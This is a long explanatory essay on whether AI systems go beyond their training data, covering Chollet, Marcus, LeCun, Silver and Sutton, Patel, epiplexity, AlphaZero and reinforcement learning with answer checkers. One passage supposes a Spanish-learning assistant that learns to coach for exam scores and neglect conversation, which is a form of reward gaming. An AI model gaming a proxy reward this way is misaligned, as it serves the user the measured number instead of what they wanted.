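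Suppose Asha and Ben both learn a card game, and each wins 80 of 100 test games, so *S* is 0.8 for both. Let *G* be 0.5. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge and gains one unit from each practice game. Asha has played 40 practice games and Ben has played 990.

- Asha: 0.8 × 0.5 / (10 + 40) = 0.008
- Ben: 0.8 × 0.5 / (10 + 990) = 0.0004

Asha's efficiency is 20 times Ben's, although they scored the same on the test. The real gap may be larger, because Ben's 990 games probably included many of the situations in the test. If that lowers his *G* to 0.1, Asha is 100 times as efficient. But if she grew up playing a nearly identical game and started with 960 units of knowledge, her efficiency falls to 0.0004, the same as Ben's first figure.

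Language models are like Ben, with trillions of tokens of practice. By this definition, a model that passes a law exam after reading thousands of law exams has shown skill but perhaps very little intelligence. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

A high score helps to decide between two explanations only if they predict different scores. Suppose a model that can plan would solve 95 per cent of a familiar set of puzzles, and one that only retrieves from its training data would solve 90 per cent. A score in the nineties is then almost no help in telling which kind of model was tested. It isn't evidence against planning either, because a model that can plan would also do well. If the same two models would solve 90 and 5 per cent of a disguised set, one test is enough to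 tell them apart.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, though it agrees that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Oddly, the efficiency definition could also give very different ratings to two machines that behave identically from now on, because one of them needed more practice to get there. Such ratings make sense for comparing ways of learning, but someone who needs a contract checked cares about *S* and may not care about *E*.

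### Three replies

There is no agreed measure of how far a case lies from the training data. In Marcus's experiment, 15 was too far from 14, whereas a network with linear units could generalise from 5 to 1,000, so the distance depends on the learner as well as the data. Chollet's *G* measures difficulty, but it relies on finding the shortest possible program for a task, which no general procedure can do. For a commercial model, outsiders can't search the training data for similar cases.

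A critic can then call any success near the training data and any failure far from it. In a podcast excerpted in the LessWrong forum discussion *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard calls a C compiler that Claude wrote in the language Rust an interpolation, because existing compilers appeared in the training data many times. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run. A commenter in the same discussion objects that "outside the distribution" explains nothing unless it predicts failures in advance. Kambhampati's puzzles meet this requirement, since he chose the disguise beforehand for a stated reason. The prediction held for GPT-4 but holds much less well for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

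People also do worse on unfamiliar material. The psychologist Peter Wason asked people which cards they would have to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, and most got it wrong. When other researchers used a rule of the same form about drinking ages, most people got it right. A drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that a model is only retrieving. The size of the drop matters, and so does whether more time and effort can make up for it. A patient person could write out the rules of disguised Blocksworld and work through them, so it is hard to excuse GPT-4's fall from 210 puzzles to 1 by pointing out that people struggle with unfamiliar material too.

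The remaining reply is that training data covering most tasks may be enough in practice. Marcus himself wrote in 2018 that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Developers can't have infinite data, but they can keep adding examples of whatever their models get wrong, such as odd numbers when a model has been trained only on even ones. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus answers that unusual cases are still the great weakness of neural networks.

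How much this matters depends on the job. Suppose 98 per cent of the steps in some work are familiar, and a model succeeds on those and fails on the rest. It will get through 50 independent steps in a row only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). Broad coverage may therefore be enough for short questions but far from enough for a month's work, unless the model can notice and correct its mistakes.

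### What the three critics say in 2026

Marcus argues that recent progress vindicates his view. In April 2026 he wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that language models still have "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization". He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. He cited a Tufts University study on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces. With three pieces, a hybrid robot system succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the best purely neural system 34 per cent. With four, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and all the purely neural systems failed. Marcus acknowledged that the hybrid was built for the task.

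That month he also called the programming assistant Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he credited its success to the rule-based code that Anthropic's engineers put around the model, not to larger models. Such code can't explain the planning results of Corrêa and colleagues, whose models worked without tools. In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and said it was "extraordinarily vindicating" that it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games. He added that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was. Astra wrote these descriptions itself, which suggests that training can produce at least some of the symbol handling Marcus had expected engineers to add.

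Kambhampati's position has moved a little further. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he still describes what models do as approximate retrieval, but places it "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, and closer to pattern matching. He doesn't think the working a model writes out records how it reached its answer, and compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory. In 2025 his lab replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. This weakens the case for treating the working as reasoning, though it doesn't show what the model was doing instead. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a well-known set of negative results from Apple came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

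Chollet changed his assessment of the systems earlier but kept his definition. In December 2024, as quoted by Willison (2024), he said that OpenAI's o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". He attributed that year's progress to systems that adapt while they work on a problem, and maintained a year later, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". This October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his harsher remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, but that remark comes from an older podcast and predates o3. In March 2026 Chollet launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026)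 describes his aim as measuring how efficiently the system learns them.

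## The view that present systems cannot learn for themselves

Chollet rates a system by how efficiently it learns. Other critics say that present systems barely learn after training. These critics often conflate three abilities that are easier to tell apart in a person.

Suppose a new clerk at the lost-property office notices, without anyone telling her to look, that people who lose things on the airport train have often left the country before they ask about them. She starts keeping those items longer. This is autonomous learning, in which the learner chooses what to attend to, try and keep. She needed only four or five cases to see the pattern, and researchers call this ability to learn from few examples sample efficiency. A year later she still remembers the pattern and hasn't forgotten the rest of her job, which is continual learning.

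A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that works out the office's private code from six items in its context has learned from few examples, but it loses the code when the context ends. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect on the weights, but engineers set it up. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but it played tens of millions of games against itself, and engineers had given it the rules and the goal.

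### Observation, action and control

Dupoux and colleagues compared deployed models with children and concluded that the models learn "essentially nothing". A toddler with a new toy may push and pull it at random, watch and copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what else the toy could do. She switches between these ways of learning without being told to.

Engineers make those choices for a language model, which is why Dupoux and colleagues call its learning "outsourced". They think this may explain some of its failures in practical use. Real life keeps changing and producing rare cases, so no fixed collection of training data, however large, will cover it permanently.

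Their proposal has three parts. System A learns by observation. At six months, for example, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost the knack with monkeys, simply from what they have seen. In a machine, developers turn each piece of data into an input *u* and a target *v*, and training then solves this problem (in slightly simplified notation):

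choose *θ* to minimise the average of *L*(*f*(*u*; *θ*), *v*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *f*(*u*; *θ*) is the network's output, and *L* is the loss. In language model pre-training, for example, *u* is the text so far and *v* is the next token.

System B learns by acting. Babies don't learn to walk by copying adults. They roll, crawl and fall over until something works. In a machine, the problem is to find a policy *π*, meaning a rule for choosing actions:

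choose *π* to maximise the average of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … 

The *r*'s are the rewards at successive steps, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

System A has trouble telling causes from correlations because it only observes, and System B may need an enormous number of attempts to learn something simple. Each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A child who can roughly predict what pushing a toy will do needs to try fewer pushes, and turning the toy over gives her a view she would not get by sitting still. But somebody still has to supply the data and targets for System A and the rewards for System B.

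System M, for "meta-control", is meant to take over much of that work. It would monitor signals such as surprise, uncertainty and, in a robot, low energy, and use them to select what to attend to, which reward to pursue, and whether to watch, act or replay a memory. If the toy did something unexpected, System M might start some poking. If the poking didn't help, it might switch to watching another child. Developers of language models put them through a long phase of System A, then a separate phase of System B, and do System M's job themselves.

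Dupoux and colleagues propose fixing System M's rules before the learner starts, and finding those rules by imitating evolution. Researchers would start many artificial learners with different settings, let each one learn through a simulated life, score it at the end, and adjust the settings for the next generation. This would take a great deal of computation, because each life yields one data point and the search might need millions of lives. Nobody has built the system. Its designers call it a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. Even then, people would design the simulated worlds and decide what counts as a successful life.

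### Experience and the limits of human data

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained to imitate human thought takes over people's mistakes along with their knowledge. A system trained this way 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that can't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

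Silver and Sutton think human ratings impose a similar ceiling. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, a recipe better than the expert can appreciate gets a poor score, and training steers the system away from it. A score from somebody who bakes the cake and tastes it depends on the result, so they call it a grounded reward. Since people can still provide grounded rewards, Silver and Sutton's objection is to judging an action before seeing its results.

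Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking each step.

AlphaProof, though, learned from a proof checker that gives a definite verdict within moments, and few other activities provide such feedback. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved beyond simulators with clear rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They answer that the world offers many measurements that could serve as rewards, such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels, and that a network could learn to combine them according to what a user wants. A system that helps someone learn Spanish could use the person's exam results, but it might learn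 to coach for the exam and neglect conversation, and the user would then have to notice and complain. Silver and Sutton expect corrections of this kind, and say that a little human data could support a great deal of autonomous learning.

The ceiling argument applies in full only to systems that purely imitate people or learn from human ratings. Developers now also train language models on programs and proofs that software can check, and Silver and Sutton treat this as a sign that the change they want may have begun. They also complain that little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, which is still true of most products. Unlike Dupoux and colleagues, Silver and Sutton say a system is learning if it adapts to feedback within its context, even if its weights don't change.

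Sutton has since added an argument for continual learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an investor's podcast page, describes the "big world hypothesis" that he and his former student Khurram Javed hold. According to their hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can learn only an approximation of it, which it has to keep updating. Even a machine that started with perfect data would have to do this, because it might later encounter a part of the world that its approximation had left out.

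Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way. Silver has founded another company, Ineffable Intelligence, which uses no pre-training and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. This plan is bolder than AlphaProof's, which began with human proofs. It also gives up the broad knowledge a language model gets from text, so success in a game or in mathematics would not show that it can work for everyday life.

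### Models of the physical world

LeCun also resigned from Meta to pursue an alternative, launching AMI, a company that aims to build AI that understands the physical world (CNIL, *From language models to world models*). In his lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table, which any ten-year-old can do without training, or learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can.

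LeCun's answer is that people and animals have a world model, which he defines as something that predicts the outcome of a possible action from an observation. To plan, an agent tries out sequences of actions in its world model and picks one that should reach the goal. His example is getting from his office at New York University to Paris. The overall plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes a goal with its own more detailed plan, which is to go down to the street and take a taxi. McCarthy's 1958 program was also meant to plan a trip to the airport, but from premises that people had typed in, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn the predictions from video and from its own actions.

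He argues that text can't supply enough of this knowledge, and offers a calculation:

- A language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through them.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If two million optic nerve fibres each carry one byte a second, the child's eyes have delivered about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

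So the child has already received slightly more data than the model. But most of the data from the eye is repetitive, since a nursery wall looks much the same from one second to the next. Counting bytes also doesn't show how much anyone learns from them.

Predicting video is also harder than predicting text. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a system that tries will use much of its computation on such details. LeCun's approach is to have a network summarize each scene and predict the next summary, so that it can leave out what is unpredictable. Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tried this on a large scale at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a network on over a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict a summary of what was missing. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict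 how a robot arm's actions would change the scene. Given pictures of the goal, the system used robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories. It had no training data from either laboratory and received no reward for the task.

This is good evidence that watching can reduce the amount of practice a robot needs. But the system was trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, and moving an object is much simpler than clearing a table. The system also did not learn autonomously. Engineers still did the job that Dupoux and colleagues assign to System M. They picked the sources of video, tuned their proportions by hand, filtered the largest source to resemble collections they already trusted, and froze the first network before training the second.

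LeCun tells researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except to correct a system when its plan doesn't produce the predicted result, while Silver and Sutton want much more of it. All three recommend that agents build world models and plan with them, so they disagree mainly about whether a machine should get most of its knowledge by watching or by pursuing rewards.

### How many examples people need

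Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made a different case in two essays in June 2026. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and puts the ratio at close to a million to one. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the ratio would still be 50,000 to one.

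Part of the gap comes from what people already know when they start a task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours is drawing on nearly two decades of learning about space, objects and other people. The post cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise ladders, keys or monsters by sight. When the main cues were all hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish a game that otherwise took under two.

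Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the comparison still favours people after allowing for this. He argued that nobody could give a general learning program 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a car, and expect a competent driver. If such a program existed, he said, somebody would have used it already, because that would have been far easier than what the makers of self-driving cars have done. The post's author agreed that some ideas about algorithms were still missing but thought computing power was also a large part of the problem.

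One of the three other explanations Patel considers for the gap is that evolution did our pre-training. He answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a finished set of weights, though it may have passed on a good way of learning. He adds that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, whereas a pre-trained model still needs a great many expert examples for each new skill.

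Another is that his count leaves out the senses. He estimates that including them would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent in general, which suggests that the volume of sights and sounds doesn't explain the difference. This counts against LeCun's calculation too, though less against his broader argument, since a blind child still handles things and finds out what happens.

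The remaining explanation is size. Larger networks need less data to do equally well, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has weights. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When developers divide computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so the data term could grow to about 1.8 times its original value without raising the loss. That allows *D* to shrink by a factor of 1.8 to the power of 1/0.28, or between 8 and 9, which Patel rounds to 10. Either way, increasing size alone falls far short of closing a gap of 50,000. The formula describes one family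 of networks, so it rules out closing the gap by enlarging them, but a different design might still close it.

Children might also need fewer examples than machines because they can choose what they learn. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* grants that picking the most informative experiences could in theory account for the entire difference, but doubts that it does, because the things children choose don't look especially informative. If the doubt is justified, a machine could become as autonomous as Dupoux and colleagues want and still need far more examples than a child.

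The waste may not matter to a business. Patel himself points out that developers train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. A training run that cost $1 billion and served 10 billion sessions would add ten cents to each. No human could read every public program on the internet before starting work as a programmer, but a model can, and thousands of copies can then work at once. This is a good answer where examples are plentiful or developers can manufacture them, but sharing the cost doesn't help with a skill for which no examples exist.

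### Learning on the job

That is the subject of Patel's other essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast). Software can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website, so reinforcement learning should work well for everyday computer use, yet progress there has been much slower than in programming. Patel's explanation is that developers also need to be able to run the same task over and over from the same starting point, which he calls "grindability". They can do this in programming by giving a thousand copies of a model identical copies of some unfinished software, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies trying to go through its checkout.

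Developers can get round this by building imitation websites, and Patel expects models to become good enough at programming to build them. He sees no similar workaround for starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. People have to learn such work from a few unrepeatable cases, and present training methods are poor at that.

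AI companies are betting that it won't matter. A model trained on enough different repeatable tasks may acquire a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills, and then apply it to an election it was not trained on. Patel calls this an open question and leans towards doubt, though his evidence is thin. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse when they have to use long ones, and Patel wonders whether training on short tasks likewise fails to carry over to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Even if short tasks were poor preparation, developers could train models on longer tasks where these can be repeated.

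His last complaint is that models don't learn from use after release. Use in real organisations gives a model information about what they want and exposes mistakes that no exercise would have revealed, but its weights don't change. He estimates that running models for users takes 30 to 50 per cent of a company's computing power, and none of that work improves the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship. However, companies may use some of the conversations to train a later model.

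A long enough context might make changes to the weights unnecessary. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 125 eight-hour working days come to two million words, or a little under three million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's window already holds about a million. Images and the model's own working would add many more tokens. Tests are needed to find out whether a model can make good use of so much material.

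Patel thinks that storing lessons in a model's context can't work on a large scale. Six months of lessons from one customer might fit, but the lessons from millions of customers would not. A context that only grows is also unlike human memory, which compresses experience and seems to generalise better as a result. He says notes don't solve the problem either, because they can't replace practice. In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode he imagines a beginner who tries to play the saxophone, fails, and leaves notes on the mistakes for the next student, who has never played either.

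The saxophone suits Patel's argument unusually well because playing it depends so much on tacit knowledge. A solicitor who takes over a colleague's case can learn most of what she needs from the file. She may miss that the other side's lawyer always settles late on a Friday, but if the file mentions it, she can use it the same day. Much office work is more like taking over a case than learning the saxophone, so notes and long contexts may be more useful there than Patel's example suggests. They are likely to fail first where nobody thought to write down the useful lesson.

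## The view that learning from data already yields more than was put in

People's writing may contain traces of useful lessons that nobody stated. Many people who think machines already go beyond their input start from this point. They argue that a system can't predict text very well without working out much that the text leaves unsaid. They add that computation can reveal consequences nobody has seen, and that trial and error can find solutions nobody supplied.

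### The murderer's name

In 2019, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery that reveals the criminal's name near the end. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that a model that can predict the name at that point "must have figured out" the answer from the evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a 2018 Turing Award winner, has likewise argued that predicting the next word very well requires understanding the words before it.

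Finzi and colleagues point out that the novelist need not have solved the mystery. She may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards. A good predictor of the text therefore needs an ability that nobody used to write it. This counters the common assumption that a system trained to match human writing can at best do what the writers did.

Strictly, the argument applies only to a reliable predictor, since a mediocre one can have some success by naming the least suspicious character. Predicting this one word better also barely changes the average training loss. If there are six suspects and the model raises the murderer's probability from 1/6 to 0.9, the loss on the name falls from 1.79 to 0.11, but the average loss over a novel of 100,000 tokens falls by only about 0.00002. Training is likely to produce the ability to identify the murderer only if that ability also helps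 predict thousands of other words, as keeping track of who was where and who knew what probably does.

In a small experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a program generated sequences from eight symbols, using a table whose rows gave the probabilities of what came after each symbol. The network was given the table before each sequence, but with some rows missing. It learned to use the rows it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, and its final loss matched the best that these two methods could achieve together. The program only ever looked up rows, so the network had no example of estimation to copy.

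### A rule and a table

Prediction is closely related to compression. A predictor that gives the next token a probability *p* can serve as a code that stores the token in about −log₂ *p* bits. Raising the probability of "rain" from 0.02 to 0.6 in the earlier sentence about the umbrella therefore cuts the cost of storing the word from 5.6 bits to 0.7. Anyone who wants to unpack the file also needs the predictor, so a fair count includes it:

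total length = (bits to describe the predictor) + (bits to store the data using the predictor)

The minimum description length principle says that the best explanation of some data is the one with the smallest total.

Suppose the data are the answers to all 1,000,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, in a known order. There are 1,999 possible answers, so each takes about 11 bits to store, and a plain table of them takes about 11 million bits. A short program that adds in columns and carries might take 1,000 bits and could produce every answer without storing any, which would make it about 11,000 times shorter than the table.

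With only ten sums to store, the table takes 110 bits, which is shorter than the rule. The rule becomes shorter at about 91 sums. It can also be the shorter option when the data contains mistakes. If one answer in a hundred is wrong at random, storing the corrections takes about 190,000 bits, still far less than the 11 million needed for the full table. So a learner that looked for the shortest description would memorise the sums if it had seen only a handful, and switch to the rule once it had seen enough. It would then answer sums that were missing from its data.

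Language models don't learn quite this way. Training lowers the loss but doesn't penalize the network for its size, and a network with hundreds of billions of weights can store a great many lookup tables. Compression explains why finding a rule would be useful, but doesn't show whether training finds one. The next section describes how researchers have looked inside small networks to see whether they learned rules or tables.

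### The limit on adding information

An established theorem seems to leave no room for a machine to get out more than went in. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the data that *W* gave rise to, and *Y* anything that a person or machine computes from *X* without consulting *W* again. Write *I*(*X*; *W*) for the number of bits that *X* provides about *W*. The data processing inequality says that

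*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

For example, *W* might be the name of an umbrella's owner and *X* the clerk's record that the umbrella is black and came off the 8.15. No amount of work on the record will produce the name if the record does not narrow it down.

But the theorem applies to brains as well as computers. A detective who reasons from the clues to the murderer has gained no information in this sense, because the clues already contained it. In information theory, anyone who has the premises already has all their consequences, however long they take to work out. Someone who receives the number 8,051 has also received its prime factors, 83 and 97. Most people would need a few minutes to find them, and nobody knows how to factor a well-chosen 1,000-digit number in a reasonable time.

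Chess is similar. The rules fit on a page, and with unlimited time one could work out the best move in every position from them, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. By the standard measures, a machine that started with the rules and became the best player in the world would have learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures leave something out.

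Their alternative allows for limited time. Among all programs that run within a time *T*, they choose the one that gives the smallest total length in the sense used above. They call the length of that program the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer. In the example of the sums with mistakes, the 1,000-bit rule is the structure and the 190,000 bits of corrections are the randomness. Both numbers can change for the same data if the observer has more or less time.

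Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours', and they applied it 48 times. Networks then had to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looked random. With rule 54, they kept improving throughout training and learned far more structure than with the other two. Each rule takes only eight bits to write down, so running a short rule can give a learner with limited time a great deal to learn, or only output that looks random.

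This also bears on LeCun's comparison of text with what a child sees. Finzi and colleagues estimated that a collection of small pictures held more information in total than the same number of tokens of web text, but much less learnable structure. Over 99 per cent of the information in the pictures was unpredictable detail. The estimated structure was considerably greater for pictures encoded more coarsely, probably because the coarser code keeps shapes and drops detail. These results support LeCun's decision to predict summaries instead of pixels, but weaken his argument from the number of bytes.

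Epiplexity's inventors acknowledge that it measures how much structure a learner can extract, not whether that structure is useful for a particular job, and that the figures are estimates that depend on the networks used. The theorem also still applies, so a fact that can't be inferred from the data, such as the temperature of an unmeasured well, has to come from a new observation.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

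DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is the standard example of a machine that got a great deal out of very little. It became stronger than any human at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis rebuilt the method for a study of their own, and in *Impartial Games* (2022) they describe how it works. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability *P* for each legal move, and an estimate between −1 and 1 of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Training then goes round a loop:

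1. The network starts with random weights. The program has the rules and no games.
2. Before each move, the program tries out many possible continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*). *Q* is the average result so far of continuations through that move, *n* is how many there have been, *N* is the number for all moves from that position together, and *c* is a constant.
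3. The program usually plays the move it tried most often, and continues until somebody wins.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to how often the search tried each move, and its estimates closer to who actually won.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The formula in step 2 balances moves that have done well against moves the program has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has tried nine continuations. Eight went through move A, which has a *P* of 0.6 and an average result of 0.1. One went through move B, which has a *P* of 0.3 and an average result of 0. Move A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.3, and move B scores 0 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.45, so the program tries B next.

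Looking ahead usually improves on the network's initial estimate of the best move. The network is then trained to produce the improved estimate without looking ahead, so the next search starts from a better estimate and can improve on that. The program finds good moves without human suggestions, using the rules of the game to determine who won.

AlphaZero did not return anything people had put in, since no person knew how to play that well. This is true even if, as defenders of the retrieval claim can say, everything AlphaZero learned was implicit in the rules, just as a pocket calculator's answer is implicit in the rules of multiplication.

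### Trial and error with a checker

A language model working on a mathematics problem has no opponent, but a program that checks its answer can provide a similar signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several kinds of check: a comparison with the known answer, a compiler, tests that run code to see whether it works, and a proof checker. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the simplest version of this training, in which the model attempts one question several times and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

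A widely used method called GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the weights shift accordingly.

This training can change how a model works as well as how often it is right. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, began stopping to reconsider its own working. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the model developed this habit spontaneously, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that such behaviours arise from the training and that nobody programmed them in. On this view, answer checkers do for mathematics and programming roughly what the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.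 The most striking results its supporters can cite are some recent proofs by language models, which a later section covers.

### Whether the training adds anything

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, doubted that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it could not already do. They compared models before and after this training, giving each model as many as hundreds of attempts at a problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

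Whether training appears to improve a model can depend on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Suppose the original model solves each of 100 problems on 5 per cent of its attempts, while the trained model solves 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the score from about 5 to 60. With 128 attempts, the original model solves practically all 100 and the trained one still solves 60. Training has made the model more reliable but has reduced the range of problems it can solve.

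Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested several models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with between 7 and 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

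Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had correctly answered 25 problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The overall pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass the tests. The original models' correct attempts also tended to be long and to include some reconsidering, which makes it less likely that trial and error created this habit from nothing.

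Part of the explanation for the result is that the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is 0. Trial and error therefore helps least with the problems the model can't yet solve. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* adds that rewards are especially scarce when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

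Still, greater reliability can matter more than the phrase "already able to" suggests, especially in long tasks. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 50 to 95 per cent, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from about 0.1 to 60 per cent. The original model's rare successes are also useful only to someone who can recognise them among a hundred failures.

Yue and colleagues' result also concerns only one stage of training, reinforcement learning. If the original model can solve a problem that appeared nowhere in its data, it has gone beyond what people put in, even if reinforcement learning adds no new abilities.

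Other researchers dispute the result itself. The 2025 paper ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning) argues that the training has to go on for much longer. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) accept that longer, carefully controlled training can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but they took a different approach. They gave a model up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. They then picked ten that it had solved only with difficulty and ten that it had not solved, trained it on a teacher's solutions to these twenty, and went back to trial and error. They did this three times.

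With around 60 worked solutions from a teacher added to training, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, averaged over five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary trial and error lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues have shown that the limit on what models can solve can be raised, but not that trial and error can raise it unaided, because the teacher's solutions came from outside. The tests used other problems, so the models learned something from those few solutions that they could apply more widely.

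All these experiments used fairly small models. Outsiders can't easily repeat them on the leading commercial systems, because the companies don't release the versions from before reinforcement learning. It is therefore unknown how much the far longer training of those systems has added.

### A children's game that self-play did not master

Self-play avoids the problem of attempts that all fail, because somebody wins every game. But the result only helps if the network can connect it with the position on the board. Zhou and Riis showed how a network can fail to do this in Nim. In this game, players take turns removing as many counters as they like from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

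Charles Bouton published a simple solution to Nim in 1901. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. If any count is odd, some move makes them all even, and that move wins. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five 1s. Removing the whole heap of nine leaves zero, two, two and four, so it is a winning move.

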